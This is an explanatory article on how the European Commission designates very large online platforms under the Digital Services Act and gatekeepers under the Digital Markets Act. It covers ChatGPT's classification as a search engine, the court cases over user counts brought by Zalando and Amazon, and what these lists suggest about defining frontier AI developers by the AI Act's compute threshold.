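# How the EU designates very large platforms and gatekeepers, and what that teaches about listing frontier AI developers

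## What is a designation list, and why might AI regulation need one?

A designation list is a public register of firms, services or products that a regulator has placed under stricter rules through a formal decision naming each one. The European Union keeps two such lists for the technology industry. The list under the Digital Services Act (DSA) names very large online platforms and search engines, including YouTube, TikTok and, since August 2026, ChatGPT. The list under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) names gatekeepers, which are companies such as Apple and Amazon that control an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides who goes on both lists. Lawmakers who want to put special duties on the most advanced AI must also decide whom those duties cover, and they have much less experience doing so.

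### What the two laws are for

The DSA deals with illegal content online and with the wider effects of online services on their users and on public life. It sets rules for platforms of every size, but its most prominent rules apply only to the biggest services, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population (Peers, 2026). A listed provider must assess the systemic risks of its service, submit to independent audits, give users a choice over how the service recommends content, keep an archive of its advertisements and open data to researchers. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026), whose title uses the abbreviation for a very large online platform, explains that listing is based on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The risks range from the spread of illegal content to effects on minors, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's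 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and a newly listed service has four months to comply. Listing also makes the Commission a supervisor of the service, with the power to investigate it, alongside a national regulator (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By November 2026 the Commission had fined three listed services: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

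The DMA deals with market power. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives it two main aims, contestability and fairness. Contestability means that other firms can overcome barriers to entry and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness means that a gatekeeper does not exploit the businesses that depend on it. Ordinary competition law pursues abuses after they happen, one case at a time. A staff document to the same review, circulated by the Council of the European Union, repeats the finding that this approach could not deal with the risks on its own, so the DMA sets rules in advance for a limited number of very large platforms. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. It must, for example, ask users before combining their personal data across its services, and let app developers point customers to better offers elsewhere.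 Each year it publishes a compliance report and takes questions from business users at public workshops. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) lists fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google up to October 2026.

The DSA and DMA have different aims, so their lists differ. Wikipedia, with a reported 151.1 million monthly users in the EU, is only on the DSA list, and Windows is only on the DMA list.

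A company that disputes its listing under either law can ask the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the Commission's decision. That court's ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. Apple lost in the General Court on 8 July 2026 over the listing of its App Store and its iPhone operating system. It had two months and ten days to appeal after being notified of the ruling, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

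### Being named, or fitting a definition

Both laws work by designation, which means that the strictest duties begin when the Commission adopts a decision naming a particular company or service. Historic buildings are often protected in the same way. An authority assesses a particular house, decides that it deserves protection and enters its address in a register. From then on, the owner needs permission to change the windows.

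The alternative to designation is self-classification, where a law defines a category and its duties apply to whoever fits it, without an official decision. In many countries, for example, anyone who earns more than a certain amount has to file an income tax return, even if the tax office doesn't know about them.

Real laws mix designation and self-classification. Under the DMA, companies check their own figures and must notify the Commission when they meet the thresholds, according to a Commission text reprinted by EUbusiness. The gatekeeper's duties apply only after the Commission designates the company. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches in its own way, while American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on self-classification.

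A public list lets everyone see who is covered. OpenAI, its competitors and its users all know that ChatGPT's extra duties begin in January 2027. The regulator knows how many services it has to supervise and can hire accordingly. It also knows which firms to charge if it wants them to pay for their own supervision.

A public list also lets outsiders check the regulator's decisions. The European Commission's page of listed services gives each one's user figure, its designation date and every formal step since, from requests for information to fines. Booking.com's entry, for example, gives only "above 45" million, while most others give a specific number. Outsiders can also challenge a decision not to list a company. Opera, which makes a rival web browser, went to the General Court over the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft for its Edge browser. The case was still pending when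 the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) came out in May. If companies instead classify themselves, a rival that thinks one has wrongly claimed to be exempt can complain to the regulator, but has no decision to challenge in court.

The first drawback of designation is delay. OpenAI reported 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT in October 2025, far above the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* described how the Commission was then still working out whether a chatbot fitted the law's categories. The Commission designated the service on 31 August 2026. Designated services have four months to comply, so the duties apply about fifteen months after OpenAI's report. An AI model may well have a successor by then, whereas an online marketplace will probably have changed little.

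Litigation takes even longer. Apple's judgment came nearly three years after its designation in September 2023. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, lost in the General Court in 2024 and appealed. In October 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that it lose again, as The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported, but the court has not yet ruled. TikTok has stayed on the list in the meantime, so suing has not postponed its designation. But courts can be slow to correct mistakes. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had not explained its reasoning adequately. The Commission had taken Marketplace off the list more than a year earlier, as News Ghana's *Meta Loses Messenger Case But Wins On Marketplace* pointed out.

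### The parts of a list

Any list of this kind, for platforms or for AI, has six parts.

- The unit, meaning the thing that an entry names. The DSA lists services, so Google appears five times, with five separate user counts. The DMA lists companies together with their services, and the AI Act lists models. The choice can end in court: part of Apple's case was about whether the versions of the App Store on its different devices were one service or several. The General Court held that they were one.
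- The trigger, the fact that makes something a candidate. For the DSA it is a number of users, and for the AI Act it is mainly an amount of computation.
- The source of the data. Most user figures on the DSA list come from the providers themselves. For Pornhub the Commission made its own determination.
- The way in: the steps between trigger and entry, with whatever chance the company has to object. A second route may exist for candidates below the numbers, such as the one by which the Commission is investigating the cloud computing services of Amazon and Microsoft.
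- The way out. Each of the two EU lists has lost one name so far, both in 2025: the video-chat site Stripchat from the DSA list in May, and Facebook Marketplace from the DMA list in April.
- The upkeep of the threshold. A number that picked out the right candidates when the law passed may pick out the wrong ones later, and somebody has to notice and change it.

Upkeep is easy to neglect in the platform laws, because their candidates change slowly. It matters a good deal more for AI.

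### How long the lists are

The DSA list began in April 2023 with 17 platforms and 2 search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023). Ten additions and one removal had brought it to 28 services by 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined. The Commission's update of 6 November 2026 shows the same 28 services, of which 25 are platforms and 3 are search engines (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT).

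The DMA list began in September 2023 with six companies, and Booking joined in May 2024. In both its April and May 2026 reports, the Commission counted seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services. The law uses that term for the kinds of service, such as search engines, app stores and browsers, that can put a company on the list.

| Gatekeeper | Core platform services | Number |
|---|---|---|
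| Alphabet | Google Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, advertising | 8 |
| Amazon | Amazon Marketplace, advertising | 2 |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari | 4 |
| Booking | Booking.com | 1 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 1 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, advertising | 5 |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Windows | 2 |

The court rulings of June and July 2026 did not change these numbers, because Marketplace was already off the list and Apple lost. The next change is probably close. According to unnamed sources in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, the Commission was preparing at the end of November 2026 to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, with the final decision due within weeks. That would bring the number of services to 25, but the number of gatekeepers would stay at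 seven because Amazon and Microsoft are already on the list.

### Are frontier developers few and easy to find?

One might think that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, don't need a designation list because there are only a handful of them and everyone knows their names.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different tasks, carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need 10^6 seconds, which is less than twelve days. The threshold is therefore a rough test of access to a very large and expensive cluster of chips,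 which few companies had when the law passed. Compute is also more practical than a count of users because the developer can know the figure before it releases the model, whereas users can be counted only after launch.

The same calculation shows why a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. A training run of that size takes half as long with chips that are twice as fast, or with twice as many chips, and more companies can afford one each year.

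In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, a voluntary document setting out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The web edition of its chapter on safety and security, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, opens with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but that it might soon stop picking out only the most advanced ones. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years.

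The assumption of 5 to 15 refers to companies, while the forecast of "hundreds" refers to models. One company can release many models, so the forecast does not by itself show that the number of companies will exceed the assumption. The 5 to 15 figure is what the drafters had in mind when they decided how demanding to make the rules, not a count of actual companies. It still matters, because duties that suit a dozen of the best-funded laboratories may be badly out of proportion for a company that crosses the threshold some years later with a middling model.

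It matters for the regulator as well. The same statement backed a proposal for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team that implements the Act. A hundred people can follow fifteen companies closely but could not give hundreds of models the same attention.

Whether a longer list would be a failure depends on what the list is for. The chairs read the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as relative, covering dangers specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a fixed compute threshold is bound to become a worse proxy for systemic risk as the most advanced models improve. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users does not have this problem, because the EU's population changes slowly. If the danger instead depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its rivals can do, the list ought to grow, because a model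 that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2025 does not become safe when stronger ones arrive. But a compute threshold also poses a problem on this view, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally dangerous model while staying below the threshold.

The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold, explore criteria other than compute, or publish enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks at the frontier. They also asked for a fast and reliable way for a provider to contest the presumption when its model crosses 10^25 FLOP. The DMA already has a similar process for companies that meet its numerical thresholds. When Apple argued in November 2025 that its advertising and maps services were not important gateways, the Commission had 45 working days to assess the claim.

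## How does a service get onto the Digital Services Act list?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers to publish their user numbers under Article 24, and the Commission then decides under Article 33 whether to list a service. For most services the main question is how many users they have, but with ChatGPT the Commission also had to work out whether a chatbot is a search engine.

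### From a user count to a decision

Article 24 requires the provider of an online platform or online search engine to publish, at least once every six months, the service's average monthly active users in the EU over the previous six months. The law calls these users "recipients". Legally, an online platform is a service that stores what its users provide and makes it available to the public, as social networks, marketplaces and app stores do. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023, as Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation* reported.

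Services far below the threshold also publish their user numbers. The search engine DuckDuckGo has reported a figure for every half-year since then, most recently 22.2 million, according to its *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*. Small companies that run platforms (roughly, those with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover) don't have to publish, but regulators can still ask them for their number.

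The Commission can request an up-to-date figure at any time. So can the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the provider has its EU base. Both can also ask how the provider calculated the figure and what data it used. A coordinator that believes a service has reached the threshold must inform the Commission.

Article 33 sets the threshold at 45 million users, and a service with exactly that many qualifies. For example, the European Commission's list includes the pornography site XNXX, with 45 million. If the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must change the threshold so that it again equals 10% of the population.

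The Commission may rely on the figure that the provider published, on the provider's answers to further questions, or on any other information it has. It can decide immediately if it uses the published figure, but otherwise it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow ten working days for a reply. This makes sense because a provider hardly needs a hearing about a number it produced itself, but it also makes the hearing mainly useful for arguments about counting. Article 33 has no separate procedure for a provider that accepts the count but denies that it runs a platform or a search engine, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

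The Commission can designate a service even if its provider publishes no user numbers. Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, lets the Commission rely on other evidence, even if the provider also ignores the invitation to comment. Failing to publish the numbers also breaches Article 24, and the national regulator can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Booking.com is on the list without a precise figure, and a footnote to its entry reserves the Commission's right to take action under Article 24(2), which contains the duty to publish.

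A silent provider poses a more practical difficulty, because the Commission has to notice the service and gather evidence that would survive a challenge in court. That may be feasible for a website, since several companies sell estimates of web traffic. It would be much harder for one feature inside a larger product. For example, outsiders would struggle to work out how many ChatGPT users had triggered a web search in a given month.

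Once the Commission has decided, it notifies the provider, the national coordinator and the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit. It must also publish the list in the EU's Official Journal and keep it up to date. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider.

The Commission can name a service long before it publishes its reasons for listing it. Its web page links to the decisions on all 19 services in the first round. Of the ten services added later, only Shein had a published decision by 6 November 2026. The other nine entries, three of them from December 2023, carry the note "decision not yet available". Outsiders can therefore see that a service is on the list, and usually its user figure, but may be unable to read why the Commission thought the law applied.

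### The rounds so far

The dates and user figures below come from the Commission's list as it stood on 6 November 2026. The running totals follow from the dates.

| Date of decision | Change | EU users on the list (millions) | Services listed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | 17 platforms: AliExpress, Amazon Store, App Store, Booking.com, Facebook, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikipedia, X (then Twitter), YouTube, Zalando. 2 search engines: Bing, Google Search | From 45.2 (LinkedIn, logged-in users) to 416.6 (YouTube) | 19 |
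| 20 December 2023 | Pornhub, Stripchat, XVideos | Above 45; now below 45; 160 | 22 |
| 26 April 2024 | Shein | 108 | 23 |
| 31 May 2024 | Temu | 75 | 24 |
| 10 July 2024 | XNXX | 45 | 25 |
| 27 May 2025 | Stripchat removed | Below 45 | 24 |
| 26 January 2026 | WhatsApp | 51.7 | 25 |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox | 159.1; 57.2; 46.6 | 28 |

The Commission designated the first round of 19 services only 67 days after the first user figures were due. Since then, it has added services one or three at a time, and it added none between July 2024 and January 2026.

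The Digital Services Act list can name a whole app when only part of it led to the designation. WhatsApp's figure of 51.7 million users is low for such a popular messaging app because it covers only Channels, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising. Channels fits the definition of a platform because it lets an account broadcast to anyone who follows it. People who only exchange private messages are not counted, since those messages don't reach the public. Similarly, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

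### How long ChatGPT took

OpenAI also counts only part of its product. Its web page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the number of people who use "ChatGPT search", the chatbot's online search features, but no number for ChatGPT as a whole.

Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. That was 3.7 million short of the threshold. The figure rose to 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025. Travel Tomorrow reproduced a social media post of 21 October 2025 that quotes this number, so OpenAI had published it by then.

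The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, a little over ten months (314 days) after that post. Counting to 1 January 2027, the duties begin between fourteen and fifteen months (437 days) after the post.

This understates the delay, because a six-month average lags behind a service that is growing quickly. The average rose from 41.3 million users over the winter of 2024–25 to 120.4 million over the next six months, which suggests that the count for a single month had probably passed 45 million before the end of March 2025. On that estimate, OpenAI did not have to publish a figure above 45 million until roughly half a year later. Averaging stops a service from qualifying because of one unusual month and does little harm when a marketplace grows by a few per cent a year, but it adds considerably to the delay when a product triples its users in half a year.

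Most of the wait, however, came after publication. In October 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that officials were assessing OpenAI's information. He said they would have to analyse "case-by-case" whether large language models came under the DSA, according to GDN Online. On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year, Agence Europe reported. The Commission missed that target by five months.

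By then OpenAI had published another figure, 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, which the Commission's list uses. OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

Part of the DSA still applied to ChatGPT during the delay. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. Those rules require services to publish user numbers, which is why OpenAI's figures exist. Designation added stricter duties.

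The DSA has one advantage over a law that lists individual AI models. Its list names the service, so OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without a new designation. The company will have to assess ChatGPT's risks every year, and also before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects these assessments to be more dynamic than those for older kinds of platform, because model updates and new features change AI services so often.

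### The case for calling a chatbot a search engine

ChatGPT search was big enough by OpenAI's figures, but size only matters if the service belongs to one of the law's two categories. The definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject. An intermediary service is, broadly, one that transmits or stores information for other people. The search results can take any form. The EU adopted this wording in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

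The argument for including chatbots is based more on what the service does for its user than on the technology. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) give the fullest version in *Between search and platform*. When ChatGPT has access to the web, it can judge that a question calls for a search, find relevant pages and answer with a summary and links. The definition allows results in any format, so a few written paragraphs should qualify as well as a list of links. People can also make ChatGPT the default search tool in their browser, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of queries.

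ChatGPT can't reach every website, because publishers can opt out. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" in the Act's definition of a search engine allow for such gaps. Google is undoubtedly a search engine, yet by their figure it indexes about 400 billion documents, out of trillions of pages.

They also cite Recital 119 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act. It describes AI systems that provide online search engines, such as a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer. This is probably the best evidence for the functional reading, because EU lawmakers wrote it with chatbots in mind. However, a recital creates no duties, and this one belongs to a law passed after the Digital Services Act.

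Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, adds two arguments that seem weaker. One cites as precedent the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, in which the Commission put substance over formal classification when deciding who counted as the "provider" of the service. But that decision concerned who provides a service, not what kind of service it is.

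The other argument is economic. Chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than traditional search engines do, and the article treats this harm as evidence for the functional reading because it takes designation to depend on identifying systemic risks. But Article 33 doesn't require a finding of systemic risk. A service qualifies by its type and number of users, and the provider assesses the risks afterwards. The harm to publishers is a good reason to want ChatGPT on the list, but it doesn't help show that ChatGPT meets the definition.

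The European Commission accepted the functional reading in a few sentences of its press release. It said ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". On this reasoning, a product can qualify even if searching the web isn't its main purpose, as long as enough people use it that way.

### The objections

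Some lawyers have pointed out that ChatGPT has no index of its own, the constantly updated catalogue of web pages in which a traditional search engine looks up its results. Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine* explains that ChatGPT instead retrieves information from outside sources when a user asks for it. The DSA gives this objection some support, because Article 3(q) defines an active user of a search engine as someone who submits a query and sees information "indexed and presented" on its interface.

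The objection looks weak. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that the definition of a search engine doesn't mention an index, and that Article 3(q) doesn't specify who does the indexing. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT search uses third-party search providers, so the information users see may well come from another company's index.

A more serious difficulty is that the DSA requires a search engine to be an intermediary. It recognises three kinds of intermediary service: those that merely transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it. It doesn't specify which kind a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts, because they store their users' queries and use them to personalise results. This is a little artificial, since it treats anyone who types in a query as asking the company to store it. But the same problem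 arises for Google Search and Bing, which have both been on the list since April 2023, so it can't be a reason to leave out only ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is different because it writes its own answers. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as a mixture of search engine, online platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, argues that no existing category covers the publishing part, because the DSA deals with how companies handle material produced by others. The functional reading explains why a summary of web pages counts as a search result, but not why text written by OpenAI's own model should fall under rules for intermediaries. Search engines and publishers are also becoming harder to tell apart, since Google and Bing now put AI-written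 summaries into their results.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is partly one, because users can build customised versions of the chatbot, known as custom GPTs, which the service stores. They wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of both parts of the product.

The Next Web warns that if a chatbot were labelled a platform, OpenAI might argue that its model's answers were somebody else's content. Platforms benefit from a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability for what its users upload. But the search engine label may carry the same risk. Hosting services in general have the safe harbour, so if search engines are hosts, as Lorente and Gardhouse maintain, OpenAI could make the same argument under that label. Under either label, it would have to persuade a court that a user had supplied the text its model wrote.

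### ChatGPT without search

ChatGPT also answers many prompts from what its model learned in training, without searching the web. If it searches for 46% of queries, it answers the other 54% this way. OpenAI's published figures don't show how many people in the EU use ChatGPT but never its web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

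Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a language model is also searching when it answers from memory. Training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, and the model retrieves information from them much as a search engine does from its index. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research which found that a fairly simple calculation on the model's internal state can approximate this retrieval for many kinds of fact.

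The comparison seems weak as a reading of the law, because the definition is about searching websites and a model that answers only from its training doesn't search any. The AI Act's recital concerns chatbots that perform searches, and the Commission's explanation of its decision also relies on web search.

It is less clear whether the listing of "ChatGPT" covers these conversations. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. The Next Web describes a much narrower decision, in which the DSA should cover a request for the names of the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. The Commission had still not published the decision by 6 November 2026, so outsiders have had little information beyond the press release.

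Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to cover ChatGPT conversations without designating them separately. Article 34 requires a listed provider to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. They are not neutral on the general question, as they have argued since 2023 for listing ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission also claims, in its press release, the power to investigate the functions behind the three new services and any related system. OpenAI could reply that this treats the main product as secondary, since most users see the chatbot as the main thing and search as an extra. No court has ruled on the point.

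The scope of the duty to assess risks matters most for harms that have little to do with finding information. Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and warned that the DSA's strongest duties might not reach risks such as emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design. The European Commission's notice does list risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being among those the three new services must assess. But if the duty covers only risks from search, a teenager's attachment to a chatbot could still fall outside it. The Commission may first show how broadly it reads its decision when it sends OpenAI a formal request for information.

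Other chatbots may be covered as part of a larger service instead of being listed themselves. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X. X has been on the list since 2023, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 without listing the chatbot separately. DuckDuckGo publishes separate user figures for its search engine and its chatbot Duck.ai, which has about 0.6 million users in the EU. So a chatbot can come under the strictest duties through its own user numbers or those of a service that contains it, and which of these applies can depend on how the company packages the product.

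### Reddit and Roblox

Reddit and Roblox joined the list on the same day as ChatGPT, but their classification was less doubtful. Reddit's users post in communities on particular topics, and Roblox's users create games for others to play. The Commission classified both services as platforms because they let users spread content to the public. The AZB's *ChatGPT Faces Tougher EU Scrutiny Under New Digital Safety Rules* reported that Roblox welcomed the decision and said it was proud to be the first gaming platform with the status.

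Roblox reported 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million (about 3.6%) above the threshold of 45 million, whereas ChatGPT search had three and a half times as many as it needed. Only XNXX and, if one counts just its logged-in users, LinkedIn are closer to the threshold. Roblox has the same four months to prepare as ChatGPT and faces the same core duties, while a platform with 44.9 million users would have none of the extra duties. A small dip would not take Roblox off the list, because a service has to stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. But if Roblox had counted its users slightly differently, for example by removing more duplicate counts of people who play on two devices, it might have reported a number below 45 million.

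## Who counts the users, and what happens when the count is disputed?

Providers count their own users under both the DSA and the DMA. Roblox exceeded the DSA's threshold by 3.6%, and a choice about how to count can easily change a figure by more than that. The DSA leaves many such choices to the provider, while the DMA includes fairly detailed instructions.

### What the two laws count

Article 3(p) of the DSA defines a user of an online platform as anyone who asks it to host something or sees something it hosts. Recital 77, which explains the counting, adds that doing so once in the period is enough. People don't have to click, buy anything or open an account. Someone who looks at one marketplace listing without signing in therefore adds as much to the total as someone who shops there every day.

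The same recital says that a person who uses both a service's website and its app should count only once "where possible". Suppose 30 million people use a service, and half of them use both the website and the app without signing in. A provider that adds up the visitors to each will report 45 million, exactly the threshold. To get the correct count of 30 million, the provider has to recognise when two visits came from the same person, but the recital also says that the DSA does not require providers to track individuals. Providers may leave out bots and scrapers (programs that copy web pages automatically) if they can do so without processing more personal data. Because this is optional, two honest providers with identical traffic could publish different figures.

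Under Article 33(3), the Commission may settle these questions by setting a method for counting users in a delegated act, which is a rule that completes technical parts of an EU law. It had not done so by September 2025. That month, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*, the German online fashion shop Zalando complained that the lack of a common method "leads to an incoherent, inconsistent application of the law".

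The DMA has a method in its annex. Its thresholds are 45 million end users a month and 10,000 business users a year, so the annex defines both groups, separately for each kind of core platform service. These are some of its definitions, in simplified form:

| Service | An end user, counted monthly, is someone who | A business user, counted yearly, is a business that |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace or app store | Logs in, searches, clicks, scrolls or buys | Lists at least one item or makes a sale |
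| Search engine | Makes a query | Has a website in the search engine's index |
| Operating system | Uses a device that runs it | Develops software for it |
| Virtual assistant | Activates it, asks it a question or gives it a command | Develops at least one application for it |
| Advertising service | Sees at least one advertisement | Has at least one advertisement shown |

Under the DMA, a company is a business user of Google Search if its website appears in Google's index. But the DSA's recital excludes the owners of indexed websites from its user count because they do not actively engage with the search engine.

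The annex also tells companies which data to use. They first count people who sign in, since accounts carry the lowest risk of counting someone twice. If people can also use the service without signing in, the company must add a second figure based on other identifiers, such as internet addresses or cookies. This leaves less room for choice than the DSA does, although someone who deletes their cookies can still look like a new user.

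### Zalando's two figures

Zalando sells some goods itself, and other sellers offer goods on the same site through its Partner Programme. A shop that sells only its own stock is not an online platform, because it does not store information for anyone else. Zalando and the Commission agreed that Zalando's own sales therefore did not count as an online platform, as A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* explains. They disagreed about how many people used the part of the site where other sellers offer goods.

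In February 2023 Zalando published one user figure for the whole site and another for the Partner Programme. The whole site had 83.3 million monthly users in the EU. To estimate how many belonged to the Partner Programme, Zalando multiplied that total by the partners' 37% share of sales, according to Pinsent Masons:

83.3 million × 0.37 = 30.8 million

RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando’s VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act* rounds this to 31 million, while the court's summary gives "around 30 million". By any of these figures, Zalando was at least 14 million users below the threshold. The Commission used the figure for the whole site, which was 38.3 million above the threshold, and designated Zalando in April 2023.

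Zalando sued, and the General Court ruled against it on 3 September 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the court did agree with Zalando that only the Partner Programme made the site an online platform, and that the relevant users were therefore those who had seen information from partners.

Seeing partners' information on Zalando included noticing a product's name, manufacturer, description or photograph. Some products that both Zalando and a partner sold had a single page, with the same text and pictures for both sellers. Customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. Zalando could not say which of its 83 million users had seen partners' information, so the court held that the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

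Zalando also pointed out that it checks its partners' pictures and descriptions and sometimes changes them. The court replied that the information still came at least partly from the partners.

The ruling put the burden on Zalando to separate the two groups. To escape designation, it would have had to show that more than 38.3 million of its 83.3 million visitors had not seen a partner's product, leaving fewer than 45 million (54%) who had.

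The 37% share of sales is little help in judging whether that was so, because it measures money, and the legal test is based on the number of people. Someone who looks at twenty pairs of shoes, three of them from partners, and then buys a pair from Zalando adds nothing to the partners' sales but is still an active recipient. To illustrate the difference with a simple model, suppose 37% of the products people look at come from partners and each product a visitor views is an independent draw. The chance of seeing at least one partner's product after viewing *n* products is then 1 − 0.63ⁿ.

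| Products viewed per visitor | Share who see a partner's product | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 30.8 million |
| 2 | 60% | 50.2 million |
| 5 | 90% | 75.0 million |

In this model, Zalando's estimate is right only if every visitor looks at a single product. Real visitors don't choose at random, and someone who shops only for a brand that Zalando sells itself may never see a partner's goods. But most visitors to an online shop look at more than one item, so the true figure was probably well above 45 million.

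The court's approach could be much harsher on a shop with very few outside sellers. Suppose a retailer has 50 million visitors and partners supply 2% of the products those visitors view. If each visitor looks at ten products, the same model gives about 9 million people who have seen a partner's product. But if the retailer can't identify them, the Commission could apply the court's reasoning and count all 50 million. The retailer could keep better records, though needing to do so is hard to reconcile with the recital's statement that providers don't have to track individuals.

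Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). Its six grounds include claims that the General Court wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). The appeal was still open in March 2026, when the Council's secretariat circulated a paper on it for a meeting of the member states' ambassadors (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2026).

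### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon accepted that it had enough users but argued that the number of users was the wrong test. On 17 February 2023 it published a statement that Amazon Store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, without giving an exact figure. The Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later and designated the store in April. The General Court gives these dates in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), its 19 November judgment rejecting Amazon's case.

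A company that challenges a decision in the EU courts can also argue that the law behind it is invalid. Amazon did this, claiming that the DSA's threshold breached five fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to equal treatment. Much of its case rested on the argument that online marketplaces do not create systemic risks, however many people shop on them.

Amazon argued that a problem at one marketplace does not spread to others, whereas one bank's failure can bring down other banks because they lend to one another. The court answered that "systemic" in the DSA refers to risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. On that reading, a service can pose a systemic risk without being connected to any other.

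Amazon also argued that the advertisements and comments on its site posed little danger to elections or public debate because they were mainly about products. The court pointed out that Amazon's own advertising rules forbid political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content. Amazon did not deny that people could use advertisements or comments to spread such material.

The objection most relevant to the threshold was that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect. If so, the extra duties fall on the safer services. The court accepted that large marketplaces might have made effective checks so far, but said they could still expose a very large number of people to illegal content in future.

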